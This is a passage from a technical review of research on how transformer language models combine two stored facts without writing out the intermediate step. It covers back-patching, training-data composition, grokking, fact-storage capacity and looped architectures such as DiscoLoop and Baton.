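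For the second hop, Yang and colleagues shifted the state toward "Stevie Wonder" and checked whether the model's prediction became more like its prediction for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did 64% of the time in the smallest model and 61% in the largest. Larger models were therefore better at finding the bridge but no better at using it, and they suggest that this is why the compositionality gap did not shrink with size in early models. These figures are averages, and results varied widely between kinds of question. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a certain anthem, the second-hop figure was above 80% at every size.

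In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied where each hop happens in six models by inserting a model's internal state into a second prompt that led the model to describe what the state represented. When a model answered correctly, the bridge tended to appear in the early layers, at the end of the description (the word "Imagine" in the example), and the answer in later layers, at the end of the question. In Llama 3 8B, the bridge first appeared at layer 8.9 on average and the answer at layer 13.5, although the method found the bridge at the description in only 46% of the cases.

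Later work partly confirms this order. Balesni and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Lindsey and colleagues that found a real two-hop pathway in Claude 3.5 Haiku, alongside shortcuts. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained on chains of up to four hops handle early hops in shallow layers and later hops in deeper ones.

But this order does not always hold for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same method on questions with two to four hops. With two hops, Llama 3 8B again found the bridge before the answer. With four, the final answer first appeared at layer 4.2 on average, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. Liu and colleagues propose that the wording of a question can lead the model to recall likely answers before it has followed the chain. This early recall may be little more than a guess,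 so it doesn't show that the model can follow a chain in the wrong order.

### Moving the bridge to an earlier layer

If the bridge arrives too late for the second lookup, moving it to an earlier layer should help. Biran and colleagues tested this on questions that the models got wrong even though they knew both facts. They recorded the internal state at one token in a later layer, ran the question again, and put the recorded state into an earlier layer at the same token. They call this back-patching. It adds no information from outside the model, but the layers in between process the state a second time.

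| Model | Average layer where the bridge appears, right answers | Same, wrong answers | Failures repaired at the description | Failures repaired at the end of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 8.9 | 9.1 | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 7.7 | 7.4 | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.9 | 11.9 | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 27.1 | 29.2 | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 5.4 | 4.9 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 5.0 | 6.3 | 63% | 62% |

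These repairs show that a model often has what it needs for the right answer even when it fails. But a repair counted as successful if any pair of layers gave the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. Biran and colleagues don't present back-patching as a practical method, because a user wouldn't know which pair to choose. *Auto-Patching* (2025) trained a classifier to decide when to patch Llama 2 and reports some improvement on two-hop questions. The layer averages are also weaker evidence than the title *Hopping Too Late* suggests, because the bridge appeared later in wrong answers for four of the six models but slightly earlier for the other two.

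Similar repairs work on newer models with newly trained facts. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Qwen2.5-7B learned almost all of a set of biomedical facts but answered only 12.4% of the questions that chained two of them. Copying the state of the first entity between the most effective layers raised this to 50.4%. Random changes to the states helped much less, so the gain did not come just from having many tries. The model answered 77.4% of the questions that needed two facts in no particular order, such as which protein carries both of two drugs. That comparison favors the unordered questions because the model had practiced giving many of their answers.

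Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou (2025) found in *Back Attention* that a late bridge can also compete with the answer. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the bridge is Mozart's mother, Maria, and the answer is Leopold. Across 568 prompts about people, the model preferred the right answer 52.3% of the time, the bridge 42.4% of the time, and the first person's own spouse (here Constanze) 5.3% of the time.

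The model's state at "mother" can't depend on later words, so it is the same as in "Mozart's mother is", where the next word should be "Maria". When the model failed, the end of the prompt picked up this state at around layer 28 of 32. The last few layers then made "Leopold" more probable, but the state from "mother" made "Maria" even more probable. So the model could still partly do the second lookup, but it started too late for "Leopold" to become more probable than the bridge, "Maria".

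Yu and colleagues then added connections that let layer 6 use the states of all higher layers from a first run when the model ran a second time. Training these connections raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 11.5% to 47.8% on questions from Biran and colleagues. In the Mozart example, the trained connections brought the state at "mother" from layers 27–30 down to layer 6, much as back-patching would. But the 11.5% is for the model without any extra training, so some of the gain may come from training on such questions rather than from the connections themselves.

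### Putting the facts in the right order

Layer order alone can't easily explain why models failed completely on the invented facts about Russ and Hay. If training put each fact in a random layer of a 32-layer model, the probability that the first fact was in an earlier layer than the second would be

(1 − 1/32) / 2 ≈ 48%

Balesni and colleagues make the same argument with a rounded 50%, which they treat as a lower bound because a model may store a fact in more than one place. But their models performed at chance, which was well under 1%. Layer order could explain this only if training almost always put the facts in the wrong order or too close together.

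Their Experiment 2 tried to exclude that possibility by controlling where Llama 3 8B stored the facts:

1. The model learned the first facts (who is married to whom) while only layers 0–12 could change.
2. It learned the second facts (where the spouses were born) while only layers 12–24 could change.
3. It practiced two-hop questions about the other couples while all layers could change.

The model went through these stages twice to limit forgetting. A control model went through the same stages with all layers trainable throughout.

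When the facts were in the right order, the model's loss on immediate two-hop answers fell slightly but stayed close to chance. So putting the facts in the right order is not enough for a model to combine them, at least with this kind of training.

That doesn't rule out every version of the layer-order explanation. The weights that changed were in layers 0–12, but they could store information about Russ that much later layers turn into the name "Hay", so the bridge could still arrive too late for the second lookup. Yu and colleagues found roughly this division in Llama 2, where layers 7–20 added information about a person and layers 20–31 picked out what the question asked for. Training in stages also made the model worse at recalling single facts, and the third stage could have changed where the model stored them.

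Balesni and colleagues also tried training the model to identify the bridge internally, at layer 10 and at the last token of the bridge's description. In one version, they trained the model so that its state there would produce the bridge's name as the next token. In the other, they trained that state to resemble the bridge's input embedding, the list of numbers that represents the name before the first layer. Neither version improved the immediate answers.

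But neither version taught the model to identify the bridge for new couples. It did so almost perfectly for the couples it practiced on but stayed close to chance for the test couples. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model would have answered correctly if it had identified Hay. As Balesni and colleagues acknowledge, the model was also rewarded only for identifying the bridge, not for using it in a second lookup.

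### The bridge as an output and as an input

The main rival explanation, which Balesni and colleagues suspect, is that a state good for producing "Hay" as an output is useless as an input to the next lookup, whatever layer it is in.

Back-patching doesn't distinguish the two explanations, because it makes the bridge available earlier and may also change it into a more usable form. Other changes to the model should have different effects:

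| Change | If only timing matters | If only the form of the bridge matters |
|---|---|---|
| Store the two facts in the right order | Helps | Doesn't help |
| Insert the model's state on reading the bridge's name into an early or middle layer | Helps | Helps |
| Insert the same state near the top | Doesn't help | Helps |
| Train the bridge, at a suitable layer, to be a good output | Helps | Doesn't help |

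Experiment 2 tested the first of these, and *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) tested the others. For each two-hop question, it recorded a model's state as the model read the entity's name in a sentence such as "This is about John Lennon", then inserted that state where the question described the entity. In two Qwen models, inserting the state at an early or middle layer raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26%. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%. Inserting the same state near the top layer had no such effect, so timing does matter.

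The form of the bridge's representation also matters. The paper's last test edited facts in three models and trained the bridge toward different targets, always at the same layer and with the same strength. When the target was the state from reading the name, the models answered 62–71% of two-hop questions correctly. A state suited to producing the name gave only 22–23%, worse than ordinary fine-tuning (30%), and the name's input embedding gave 25–27%. The state therefore has to match what the model would have at that layer after reading the name. This could explain why the two rewards in Experiment 2 would have failed even if the model had learned to identify the bridge for new couples.

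Replacing the bridge entity's state without further training supported the same conclusion. After several kinds of ordinary training on an edited fact, Qwen2.5 answered 21–28% of two-hop questions correctly. Replacing its state for the bridge entity with the state from reading the new name raised this to 54–55%. In models that could already combine the facts, putting the old entity's state back lowered accuracy from 51–53% to 12–31%.

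The mismatch also seems to affect facts from pretraining. When Qwen2.5-7B knew both facts in a chain, retraining the first one with the paper's method raised two-hop accuracy from 75% to 89%, although the model learned no new facts. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%.

"Hay" differs from the familiar bridges in these tests because this person first appears in the fine-tuning data, and the model may not form a useful internal state when it processes the name either.

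Lin, Chen and Xu (2025), in *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, studied new bridges by training small transformers from scratch. They took the state that produced the bridge at the end of the first fact and used it in place of the bridge's name in the second. The models never gave the right answer, as the output-against-input explanation predicts. They then added training examples in which the models had to repeat each bridge, the equivalent of "Hay → Hay". After this, the models could answer two-hop questions they had never trained on, almost perfectly when each subject began only one chain.

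But the models may not have been doing two lookups. A much simpler model, which has no way to do one lookup after another, behaved in the same way. It gives each word in the question a score for every possible answer and adds up the scores:

score(Showing) = s(Russ, Showing) + s(spouse, Showing) + s(birth city, Showing)

The word "Hay" is not in this sum. Training on the repetition example "Hay → Hay" and the fact "Hay was born in Showing" gives "Hay" high scores for both "Hay" and "Showing". "Russ" also has a high score for "Hay", and training favors weights that reuse the same pattern, so "Russ" gets a higher score for "Showing" too. Lin and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, this model answers the two-hop questions correctly when trained with the repetition examples and incorrectly without them.

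A direct link of this kind works less well when a subject begins several chains, and accuracy fell steadily as the number of chains per subject rose to nine. Stronger regularization, which pushes training toward simpler weights, recovered much of the lost accuracy. It also made the model's internal state after the first fact more similar to its state after reading the bridge's name, as a real second lookup would require.

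## What training must contain before stored facts combine

Researchers train a small model from scratch on data they generated so that they know everything in its training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, used two kinds of training example: single facts, such as "Russ's spouse is Hay", and composed facts, such as "Russ's spouse was born in Showing". A composed fact gives the result of two hops and leaves out the bridge, which here is Hay.

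Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 entities with 20 facts each, or 40,000 single facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all of them. The training data also included composed facts, but these used only 95% of the single facts, so the model saw the other 5% only in isolation. They then tested two kinds of new two-hop question: one joined two facts that had each appeared in composed examples but never with each other, and the other joined two of the isolated facts.

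After about 14,000 training steps, the model had memorized over 99% of its training data but answered at most 9.2% of the first kind of question correctly. Wang and colleagues trained it for around 50 times as long, and accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call it grokking when a model begins to generalize long after memorizing its training examples. For the isolated facts, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps.

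### How many composed examples it takes

The speed of grokking depended on the ratio

φ = composed facts in training / single facts used to make them

The run above had φ = 7.2. With φ = 18, close to the maximum of about 19 for this data, the model reached 96.7% on new combinations before it had finished memorizing. Adding more entities at the same ratio made no difference, so the mix of training data mattered, not the amount.

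Longer chains need many more training examples. With 500 entities and 20 relations, the models in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* learned two hops from 20,000 composed questions, but needed 200,000 for three hops and 2 million for four. This is because relations can be combined in more ways as chains get longer, from 20 × 20 = 400 ways for two hops to 160,000 for four. When the first two hops of every four-hop question used the same relation, 20,000 questions were enough. Training on shorter chains first also reduced the number needed, though it still grew quickly with chain length.

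### A second copy of each fact

Wang and colleagues explain grokking by how much a model has to store. For each single fact, a model that memorizes everything stores that fact plus φ composed facts, which is 8.2 items when φ is 7.2, while a model that chains facts stores at most two. Training included weight decay, which shrinks the weights and so favors solutions that need less storage. Stronger weight decay made grokking happen sooner, as expected under this explanation.

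Two items are needed because the layers run in a fixed order. In the trained model, the layers up to the fifth found the bridge, "Hay", from "Russ" and "spouse". The layers above the fifth combined "Hay" with "birth city" to get "Showing". Hay's birthplace therefore had to be stored in the upper layers, and also in the lower layers for questions that start from Hay. Training pushes the model to store the upper copy only if the fact serves as a second hop in some composed example. The isolated facts never did, so on questions that needed them as the second hop, the model still found the correct bridge by layer 5, but the layers above had no stored fact to look up.

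The same model design had no such trouble with comparisons, such as which of two people is older. The two ages don't depend on each other, so the model retrieved both in its lower layers and compared them in its higher layers. It could then compare people whose ages had never appeared in a training comparison. This fits Greenblatt's finding that large models add two recalled numbers far more reliably than they follow a chain of facts.

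Stored facts worked better than facts in the prompt on a harder comparison task, which is rare. Some people's ages were missing from the data, so a model had to work out the answer from comparisons with other people. A small transformer trained on the facts got 99.3% right. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, got between 11% and 37%, and guessing would get 33%. But those two models date from early 2024, and the small transformer was trained only on this task.

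Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, found that their models could use a fact as the second hop of a new question only if they had seen it used that way in training. Late in training, the models could use an isolated fact as the first hop, but never as the second. For some facts that did appear in composed examples, Ye and colleagues removed only the examples that used them as second hops. The models then failed on exactly those facts in that role, even though the same facts still appeared as first hops. Finding the bridge wasn't enough either, since Ye and colleagues could read it from the middle layers in 92% of cases during the memorization stage, before the models could answer any new two-hop questions.

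*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that the upper layers lack their own copy of the facts. When a model learns "Hay was born in Showing" as a single fact, the lower layers find "Showing" and the upper layers only have to pass it on to the output, so they aren't trained to find it from "Hay". Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the upper layers alone on the isolated facts, feeding them the model's internal states for "Hay" and "birth city" instead of the words. This training included no two-hop questions, but accuracy rose substantially on those the model had previously failed.

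### Counting the copies in bits

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) looked for the second copy without inspecting the model's internals. Earlier work had found that a fully trained transformer can store about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. If immediate two-hop answers require storing each fact twice, a model of a given size should be able to hold only half as many facts.

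Suppose there are 1,024 people with 16 relations each, such as mother or boss, and each relation points to one of the 1,024. Picking one person out of 1,024 takes log<sub>2</sub> 1,024 = 10 bits. Leaving aside the bits needed for the names themselves, a model could answer every two-hop question in three ways:

| Method | Items stored | Bits | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorize every two-hop answer | 1,024 × 16 × 16 = 262,144 | 2,621,440 | 1,310,720 |
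| Store each fact twice | 2 × 1,024 × 16 = 32,768 | 327,680 | 163,840 |
| Store each fact once and use it for both hops | 1,024 × 16 = 16,384 | 163,840 | 81,920 |

Johnston and colleagues trained models with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on up to 250,000 invented people, and used the loss to estimate how much each model had learned. When models answered immediately, the estimates fit the 2-bit limit best on the assumption that each fact was stored twice. When models wrote out the intermediate step, assuming one copy of each fact fit better, since a new forward pass can use the same copy again.

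The fit is rough. The models stored only about 1.6 bits per parameter on one-hop questions, which require no combining, and the curves for two-hop questions deviated from the limit at both ends. But the three methods differ by large factors, so a rough measurement can still support one over the others.

The models' successes and failures on new questions fit this explanation. Every fact appeared in training as a one-hop question, but each experiment left something out of the two-hop training questions: certain starting people, first relations, bridge people or second relations, or certain pairings of a person with a relation in either hop. Immediate answers to the affected questions were never better than guessing. The models succeeded on a new question only when both of its halves had appeared, in the same positions, in other two-hop training questions.

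This requirement is stricter than the one Ye and colleagues found, because their models eventually learned to use isolated facts as first hops. Johnston and colleagues trained models that were close to their storage capacity, which may have left no room for that later stage, but neither experiment tested this explanation.

Writing out the intermediate step always solved the case where the second fact about the bridge had never served as a second hop, which is where immediate answers fail most consistently. It never worked when the starting person was missing from the two-hop training questions, and it gave mixed results for the other omissions. So even a model that needs only one copy of its facts can fail to apply a familiar procedure to a name it hasn't seen in two-hop questions.

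Models can also memorize the answers to composed examples instead of learning to chain facts. This happened with some small models when each person had 4 relations instead of 17. The memorized two-hop answers filled their weights before they had learned the single facts.

### Biographies of invented people

These experiments used symbols or fixed question templates. Allen-Zhu and Li used a more natural method in their 2023 paper on knowledge manipulation, part of the *Physics of Language Models* series. They wrote short biographies of 100,000 invented people, with each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They pretrained a model on the biographies, fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, and tested it on the other half.

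Varied wording mattered even for one-hop questions. Models answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when trained on five that were reworded and had their sentences shuffled.

Allen-Zhu and Li then asked questions that required the model to use a fact it recalled. They gave each of 100 majors a "luckiness" score and asked which of two people had the luckier major. After fine-tuning on 50,000 people, the model was right 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50.5% it could get without knowing anything. If it first wrote down the two majors, it was right 99.6% of the time. Writing out the majors in half of the training examples raised accuracy only to 55.0% when the model had to answer immediately.

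*Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, by Karmim and colleagues, extends this method to two-hop questions. They also gave each of 100,000 people one friend and one enemy, and split the people into two groups of 50,000, with each person in the same group as their friend and enemy. All 100,000 had five reworded biographies in the pretraining data, but only the first group appeared in composed sentences. The researchers then fine-tuned the model, a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, on questions about three quarters of the first group.

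Without any composed sentences in its training data, the model answered 97% of one-hop questions and about 1% of two-hop questions. Models up to six times larger did no better. Karmim and colleagues then tried nine kinds of additional pretraining data. Some of it was ordinary sentences, and some was records that list an entity, a relation and a value under labels. The sentence "Marcus Halloway's friend Delia Crane was born in Ashford" names the bridge, Delia Crane, while "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" leaves her out.

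| Added pretraining data | Two-hop accuracy, exposed people | Two-hop accuracy, unexposed people |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts as records | 1% | 1% |
| Composed sentences, bridge left out | 54% | 1% |
| Composed sentences, bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Composed records, bridge left out | 71% | 1% |
| Composed records, bridge named | 2% | 2% |
| Composed records, both versions | 69% | 1% |
| Composed sentences, both versions | 68% | 1% |
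| Composed sentences and records, both versions | 76% | 1% |
| All of the above | 71% | 1% |

The "exposed people" here are the quarter of the first group who did not appear in the fine-tuning questions. A model with a Llama-style design showed the same pattern, with a best score of 78%.

Sentences that name the bridge don't help by themselves, probably because of an effect like the contextual shadowing in Park and colleagues' experiments. When the model has to produce "Ashford", it has just read "Delia Crane" and can recall her birthplace directly, so it never has to connect Marcus to Ashford without seeing her name. Allen-Zhu and Li's written-out majors had the same flaw.

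The scores for exposed people are weak evidence that the model combined facts. The composed sentences covered the whole first group, including the people in the test, so the pretraining data could already include a statement that Marcus's friend was born in Ashford, and the model may have recalled it. Two results suggest that this happened often. In the best condition, the model could name a person's friend or enemy only 60% of the time, but it answered 76% of the two-hop questions. It was also right less often on questions where it knew both single facts (60%) than on all questions together, although knowing both should help a model that combines them. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the added data probably taught associations about particular people rather than a general way of combining facts. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% for everyone.

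The evidence of failure on unexposed people is stronger. The model got no two-hop questions about them right in any of the nine conditions, even when it knew both facts. Part of the failure in some conditions was forgetting, because some kinds of added data crowded out the biographies and one-hop accuracy for this group fell as low as 37%. But one-hop accuracy was still 82% in the best condition.

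### Facts that combine without composed examples of their own

Karmim and colleagues suggest that models must see composed examples in training before they can combine facts. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, found a way to train models to combine facts without such examples. They used the data design of Wang and colleagues and added each individual fact a second time, in a new format. In the two-hop question "Russ, spouse, birth city", the model identifies Russ's spouse, Hay, at the second position. The new format, "blank, Hay, birth city", puts Hay's name at that position, which trains the model to look up the birth city from there.

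With 200 entities and 20 relations, the model eventually answered all the questions about isolated facts, which had no composed examples. But it failed on these questions when only the isolated facts appeared in the new format, and it partly succeeded when only some of the isolated facts did. When the training data had no composed examples at all, it couldn't answer any new two-hop questions. Apparently, a model has to learn chaining from composed examples of some facts, and the new format then lets it chain the others too. With ten times as many entities and relations, the model improved much more slowly and hadn't reached full accuracy when training ended.

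The repetition examples of Lin and colleagues ("Hay → Hay") can replace composed examples in some settings, but not all. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves that, in a simplified setting, a model can answer two-hop questions if its training includes repetition examples, and can't otherwise. But when Venuto and Venuto used repetition examples in place of composed ones in a test with 20 possible relations at each hop, accuracy was zero. This supports the view that repetition examples create a direct link that works only for simple data.

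### From small models to large ones

Real training data may contain too few composed facts. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, counted about 0.5 composed facts per single fact in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and put the minimum for grokking at around 3.6. They had a language model generate more facts, some of them false, and after long training a small GPT-2 scored almost 100% on comparison questions. Wang and colleagues found comparison questions easier than chains, so this result is little evidence that chains would work too. The 0.5 figure also covers only one set of questions. The web contains many composed facts that no question set lists, since people constantly write things like "his wife was born in Ohio" without giving her name.

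Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that occur together in long documents could replace composed examples. The existing evidence is mixed. A document that introduces Delia Crane and then gives her birthplace names the bridge, as did the sentences from which their small GPT-2 learned nothing. But Llama 3 8B learned to answer some two-hop questions immediately when Balesni and colleagues put both facts in one document, possibly through a direct link. Llama 3 had already been trained on an enormous amount of ordinary text, while the small GPT-2 had been trained only on text about invented people.

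That difference in training data probably matters more than the difference in size. Larger models in Wang and colleagues' experiments needed fewer training steps but failed on the same questions. Lin and colleagues saw the same decline with more complex data in small models built like Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma. *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning* (2025) reports that, on a fixed set of facts, a small model trained for long enough can infer missing facts as well as a larger one. It estimates that a model can reason over at most about 0.008 bits of "graph search" information per parameter. This suggests that a model needs far more parameters to reason over facts than to store them, although the 2 bits per parameter for stored facts measures a different quantity.

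Lin and colleagues point out that pretraining on ordinary text, unlike the artificial data, teaches models to copy and restate names, which could help a model treat a name it has just recalled like one it has read. Ordinary text also uses well-known facts in many roles. Gemini 3 Pro's score of 60% on Greenblatt's strange chains is consistent with the small-model results, which required the second fact to have served as a second hop somewhere in the training data, but not in the exact chain being tested. Phrases like "the element with 86 protons", which use a fact this way, are common enough.

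In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Qwen2.5-7B used a newly edited fact as a first hop just as often when the question described the bridge in words not used in the editing. So in a pretrained model, a new first fact doesn't seem to need composed examples in the same words. This agrees with what Ye and colleagues saw in small models.

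## Models that run the same layers twice

A looped transformer runs its layers more than once before it answers, feeding their output back in as input. An ordinary eight-layer model passes the output of layer 4 to layer 5, which has weights of its own. A looped model with four layers passes it back to layer 1 and runs the same four layers again, so it does as much computation with about half the weights. If f stands for the first four layers, g for the next four and h for the state that enters the model, the two designs compute

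ordinary: g(f(h))

looped: f(f(h))

Both passes of the looped model can use any fact stored in f. The first pass can get from "Russ" to "Hay", and the second from "Hay" to "Showing". The ordinary model needs Hay's birthplace to be stored in g too. Looping therefore directly tests whether models fail only because the second lookup happens in layers that lack the fact. If so, looping should fix the problem.

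Running the same layers twice should also save space. *Towards smaller language models via layer looping* proves that a kind of looped model can store T facts and answer q-hop questions about them with a number of weights proportional to T. The best known bound for an ordinary model is proportional to q × T, which amounts to one copy of the facts per hop.

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, used the data design of Wang and colleagues to train a four-layer model that ran its layers twice. It learned to combine two isolated facts (those that no composed example had used), which an ordinary eight-layer model never did. But it learned this only long after it could make new combinations of the other facts. Massoli, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (2026), in *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?*, checked that a looped model from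 that study uses the bridges. They replaced the part of its state that encoded one entity in a ten-hop chain, and the later entities and the answer changed to match. When the new part encoded the same entity, reached through a different relation, the answer stayed the same in over 99.5% of cases.

### Which of the two facts causes the failure

Zhang and colleagues sorted the test questions by which of the two facts had appeared in composed examples, to locate the ordinary model's failure more precisely. Like the models of Ye and colleagues, their eight-layer transformer eventually learned to use a fact that had not appeared in those examples as the first hop, but not as the second.

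The model was therefore doing the first hop correctly, and a swapping experiment supports this. Suppose Hay is both Russ's spouse and Kim's boss. Zhang and colleagues took the model's layer-5 state for "Russ's spouse" in a two-hop question and replaced it with its state for "Kim's boss". Early in training this usually made the answer wrong, but later it rarely did, so the model had come to represent Hay in much the same way whichever fact it started from. States from practiced facts became interchangeable first, at about the time the model began to answer new questions about practiced facts. States from isolated facts became interchangeable later, as the model began to answer questions that start from an isolated fact. Putting random noise in the same place lowered accuracy, which confirms that the model was using this state.

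The problem was in the upper layers, because single facts train them only to pass on an answer that the lower layers have already found. Zhang and colleagues found that a linear formula could predict the final state from the layer-5 state almost perfectly for single facts, but much less well for two-hop questions. When they stopped layers 6–8 from attending to the earlier token that names or describes Hay, accuracy on two-hop questions dropped to nearly zero, while accuracy on single facts hardly changed.

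Their first fix was the extra training of the upper layers described earlier, which fed them the isolated facts as internal states. It took 7,750 training steps, compared with 3.5 million for the original model, but it only works on a model that already represents each entity consistently. The second was to make the top four layers share weights with the bottom four, so that the model loops through the same weights twice. Zhang and colleagues tested looped models in the style of GPT-2 and Llama on both invented and real facts.

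| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary GPT, invented | Looped GPT, invented | Looped Llama, invented | Looped GPT, real | Looped Llama, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practiced | Practiced | About 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Isolated | Practiced | Over 80% | 97% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Practiced | Isolated | Almost 0% | 97% | 83% | 79% | 74% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Almost 0% | 84% | 54% | 66% | 62% |

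The real facts come from Wikidata and center on 100 well-connected people. To discourage guessing, no answer could account for more than a fifth of the questions with the same two relations. The training data is still quite unlike ordinary text. It had 7.2 composed examples for every practiced fact, while Abramov and colleagues counted about 0.5 per fact in a set of Wikipedia questions. Zhang and colleagues give no score for an ordinary transformer on the real facts, so the last two columns don't show how much the loop contributed.

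Zhang and colleagues also tested access to the facts separately from the rest of what a loop does. They kept separate upper layers but trained them on all the single facts, which they fed in at layer 5 as input embeddings. The model's accuracy was then nearly 100% when only the second fact was isolated, but about 4% when both were, and it fell to about 6% when only the first was. So giving the upper layers the facts is not enough if the lower layers don't pass them the bridge in a form they can use.

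### A recalled name in the form of a word

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, found the same problem in a looped model. They made the test harder by using two networks of facts with no entities in common, each containing 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The model learned all the single facts from both networks, but its 10,000 composed examples all came from the first. A plain looped model correctly answered 71.1% of new questions about the first network and 8.3% about the second.

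The model had found the bridge. After the first pass, it gave the right entity a probability of practically 1, and it could recall every single fact in one pass. But its state at that point did not look much like the bridge's input embedding. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated, was only 0.27 for the second network. Fu and colleagues therefore mixed the embedding into the state between the two passes:

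new state = (1 − α) × state + α × embedding of the most probable word

With α = 0.1, accuracy on the second network rose to 25.9%. With α around 0.5, it was close to 100% on both networks. These results required no retraining or new facts, so they are unusually clear evidence that the form of the bridge was the obstacle.

Zhang and colleagues' plain loop probably did better because its training data had 7.2 composed examples per practiced fact instead of 2. The similarity between the model's bridge states and the embeddings was 0.68.

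DiscoLoop builds the mixing into the model. Between passes, it converts the state at every token into an average of word embeddings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each word, and adds that average to the state. Fu and colleagues report near-perfect scores on both networks, and about 95% on the second when they wrote the facts as English sentences.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, could not reproduce this. They trained DiscoLoop 32 times on the same kind of data, and it never learned to answer questions about the second network. It failed because DiscoLoop also feeds back the model's first guess at the answer. If the first pass produces a memorized answer to a training question, the second pass can copy it, and the model never has to use the bridge. When Zhang and Chen removed the feedback at the answer position only, accuracy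 on the second network reached 97% and 100% in two runs. They don't know which unreported setting let the original models avoid the copying.

Their own design, Baton, gives every token an extra slot. Between the passes, Baton fills the slot with the embedding of the word that the first pass predicts there, so the second pass can read "Hay" almost as if the name were in the question. In Baton-H, the model's ordinary state fills the slot. In Baton-Q and Baton-Q<sub>0</sub>, the slot is filled by a separate state that does not have to predict the next word. Baton-Q puts the result one token earlier than Baton-Q<sub>0</sub>.

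The table gives average accuracy on the second network, at its peak and at the end of training. Zhang and Chen trained each version in two ways, to predict only the answer or to predict every token, as language models do.

| Version | Answer only, peak | Answer only, end | Every token, peak | Every token, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baton-H | 100% | 96–100% | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q | 85% | 29% | 69% | 12% |
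| Baton-Q<sub>0</sub> | 99% | 99% | 78% | 49% |

An ordinary transformer, a plain loop and DiscoLoop never got above 1.2% with either kind of training. Zhang and Chen propose that a model needs three things to succeed:

1. Both hops go through the same computation that answers questions about single facts.
2. The bridge enters the second hop as a word embedding, just as a name in the text would.
3. The position that gives the answer can't read the answer guessed in the first pass.

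The ordinary transformer doesn't meet the first condition, the plain loop doesn't meet the second, and DiscoLoop doesn't meet the third. Zhang and Chen drew up the list partly from these failures, so experiments that change one condition at a time are better evidence. Baton-Q breaks the third condition because its early slot exposes the first guess in sentences about single facts. Hiding that slot raised its final score from 29% to 80%. Zhang and Chen also tested the second condition, and they predicted the result. When they had Baton-Q<sub>0</sub> pass on its internal state for the bridge instead of the embedding, accuracy on the second network fell from 99% to 2%, although the right bridge could still be identified from that state at least 99.9% of the time.

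This is consistent with *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, even though the input embedding was a poor target for the bridge there. That paper trained the bridge at a layer inside the model, where a name the model has read no longer looks like an input embedding. In a loop, the bridge re-enters at the first layer, where names still have that form. In both cases, models combine facts better when the recalled entity has the form it would have at that layer if it had been in the text.

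### Training on every word

In the sentence "Russ's spouse's birth city is Showing", a model trained to predict every token must predict "birth city" after "Russ's spouse's". Baton-H needs its state at that point to produce "Hay", which explains its score of zero. When Zhang and Chen stopped training it to predict "birth city" there, its score reached 93% but fell to 6% by the end of training.

Baton-Q<sub>0</sub> doesn't have this conflict, yet it too improves and then gets worse. Memorization might explain this. The training set contains only some of the possible questions about Hay, and none of its two-hop sentences are about the second network, so a model can predict the next word slightly better by learning what happens to be missing. Zhang and Chen tested this explanation by changing what Baton-Q<sub>0</sub> had to predict wherever the next word was uncertain.

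| What the model learns to predict at uncertain words | Peak | End |
|---|---|---|
| The word in the training sentence | 78% | 49% |
| How often each word follows in the training set | 93% | 73% |
| Frequencies that treat all entities alike | 93% | 58% |
| Nothing (answer only) | 99% | 99% |

The targets in the third row contain no accidental patterns to memorize, but accuracy still declined. With those targets, the decline disappeared when the model was no longer trained to predict the words before the answer in two-hop sentences. So learning to predict these words caused the decline, but Zhang and Chen don't know how.

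The model was losing the ability to do the second lookup from a bridge, even one in the right form. Late in training, it still recalled every fact about the second network, and in nearly all runs it still put the right bridge in the slot at least 86% of the time. Writing in the correct bridge by hand raised accuracy by at most 18 points. However, these were tiny models with one sentence pattern. With a different common way of encoding word positions, even answer-only training ended at 82% accuracy on average.

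### Larger looped models

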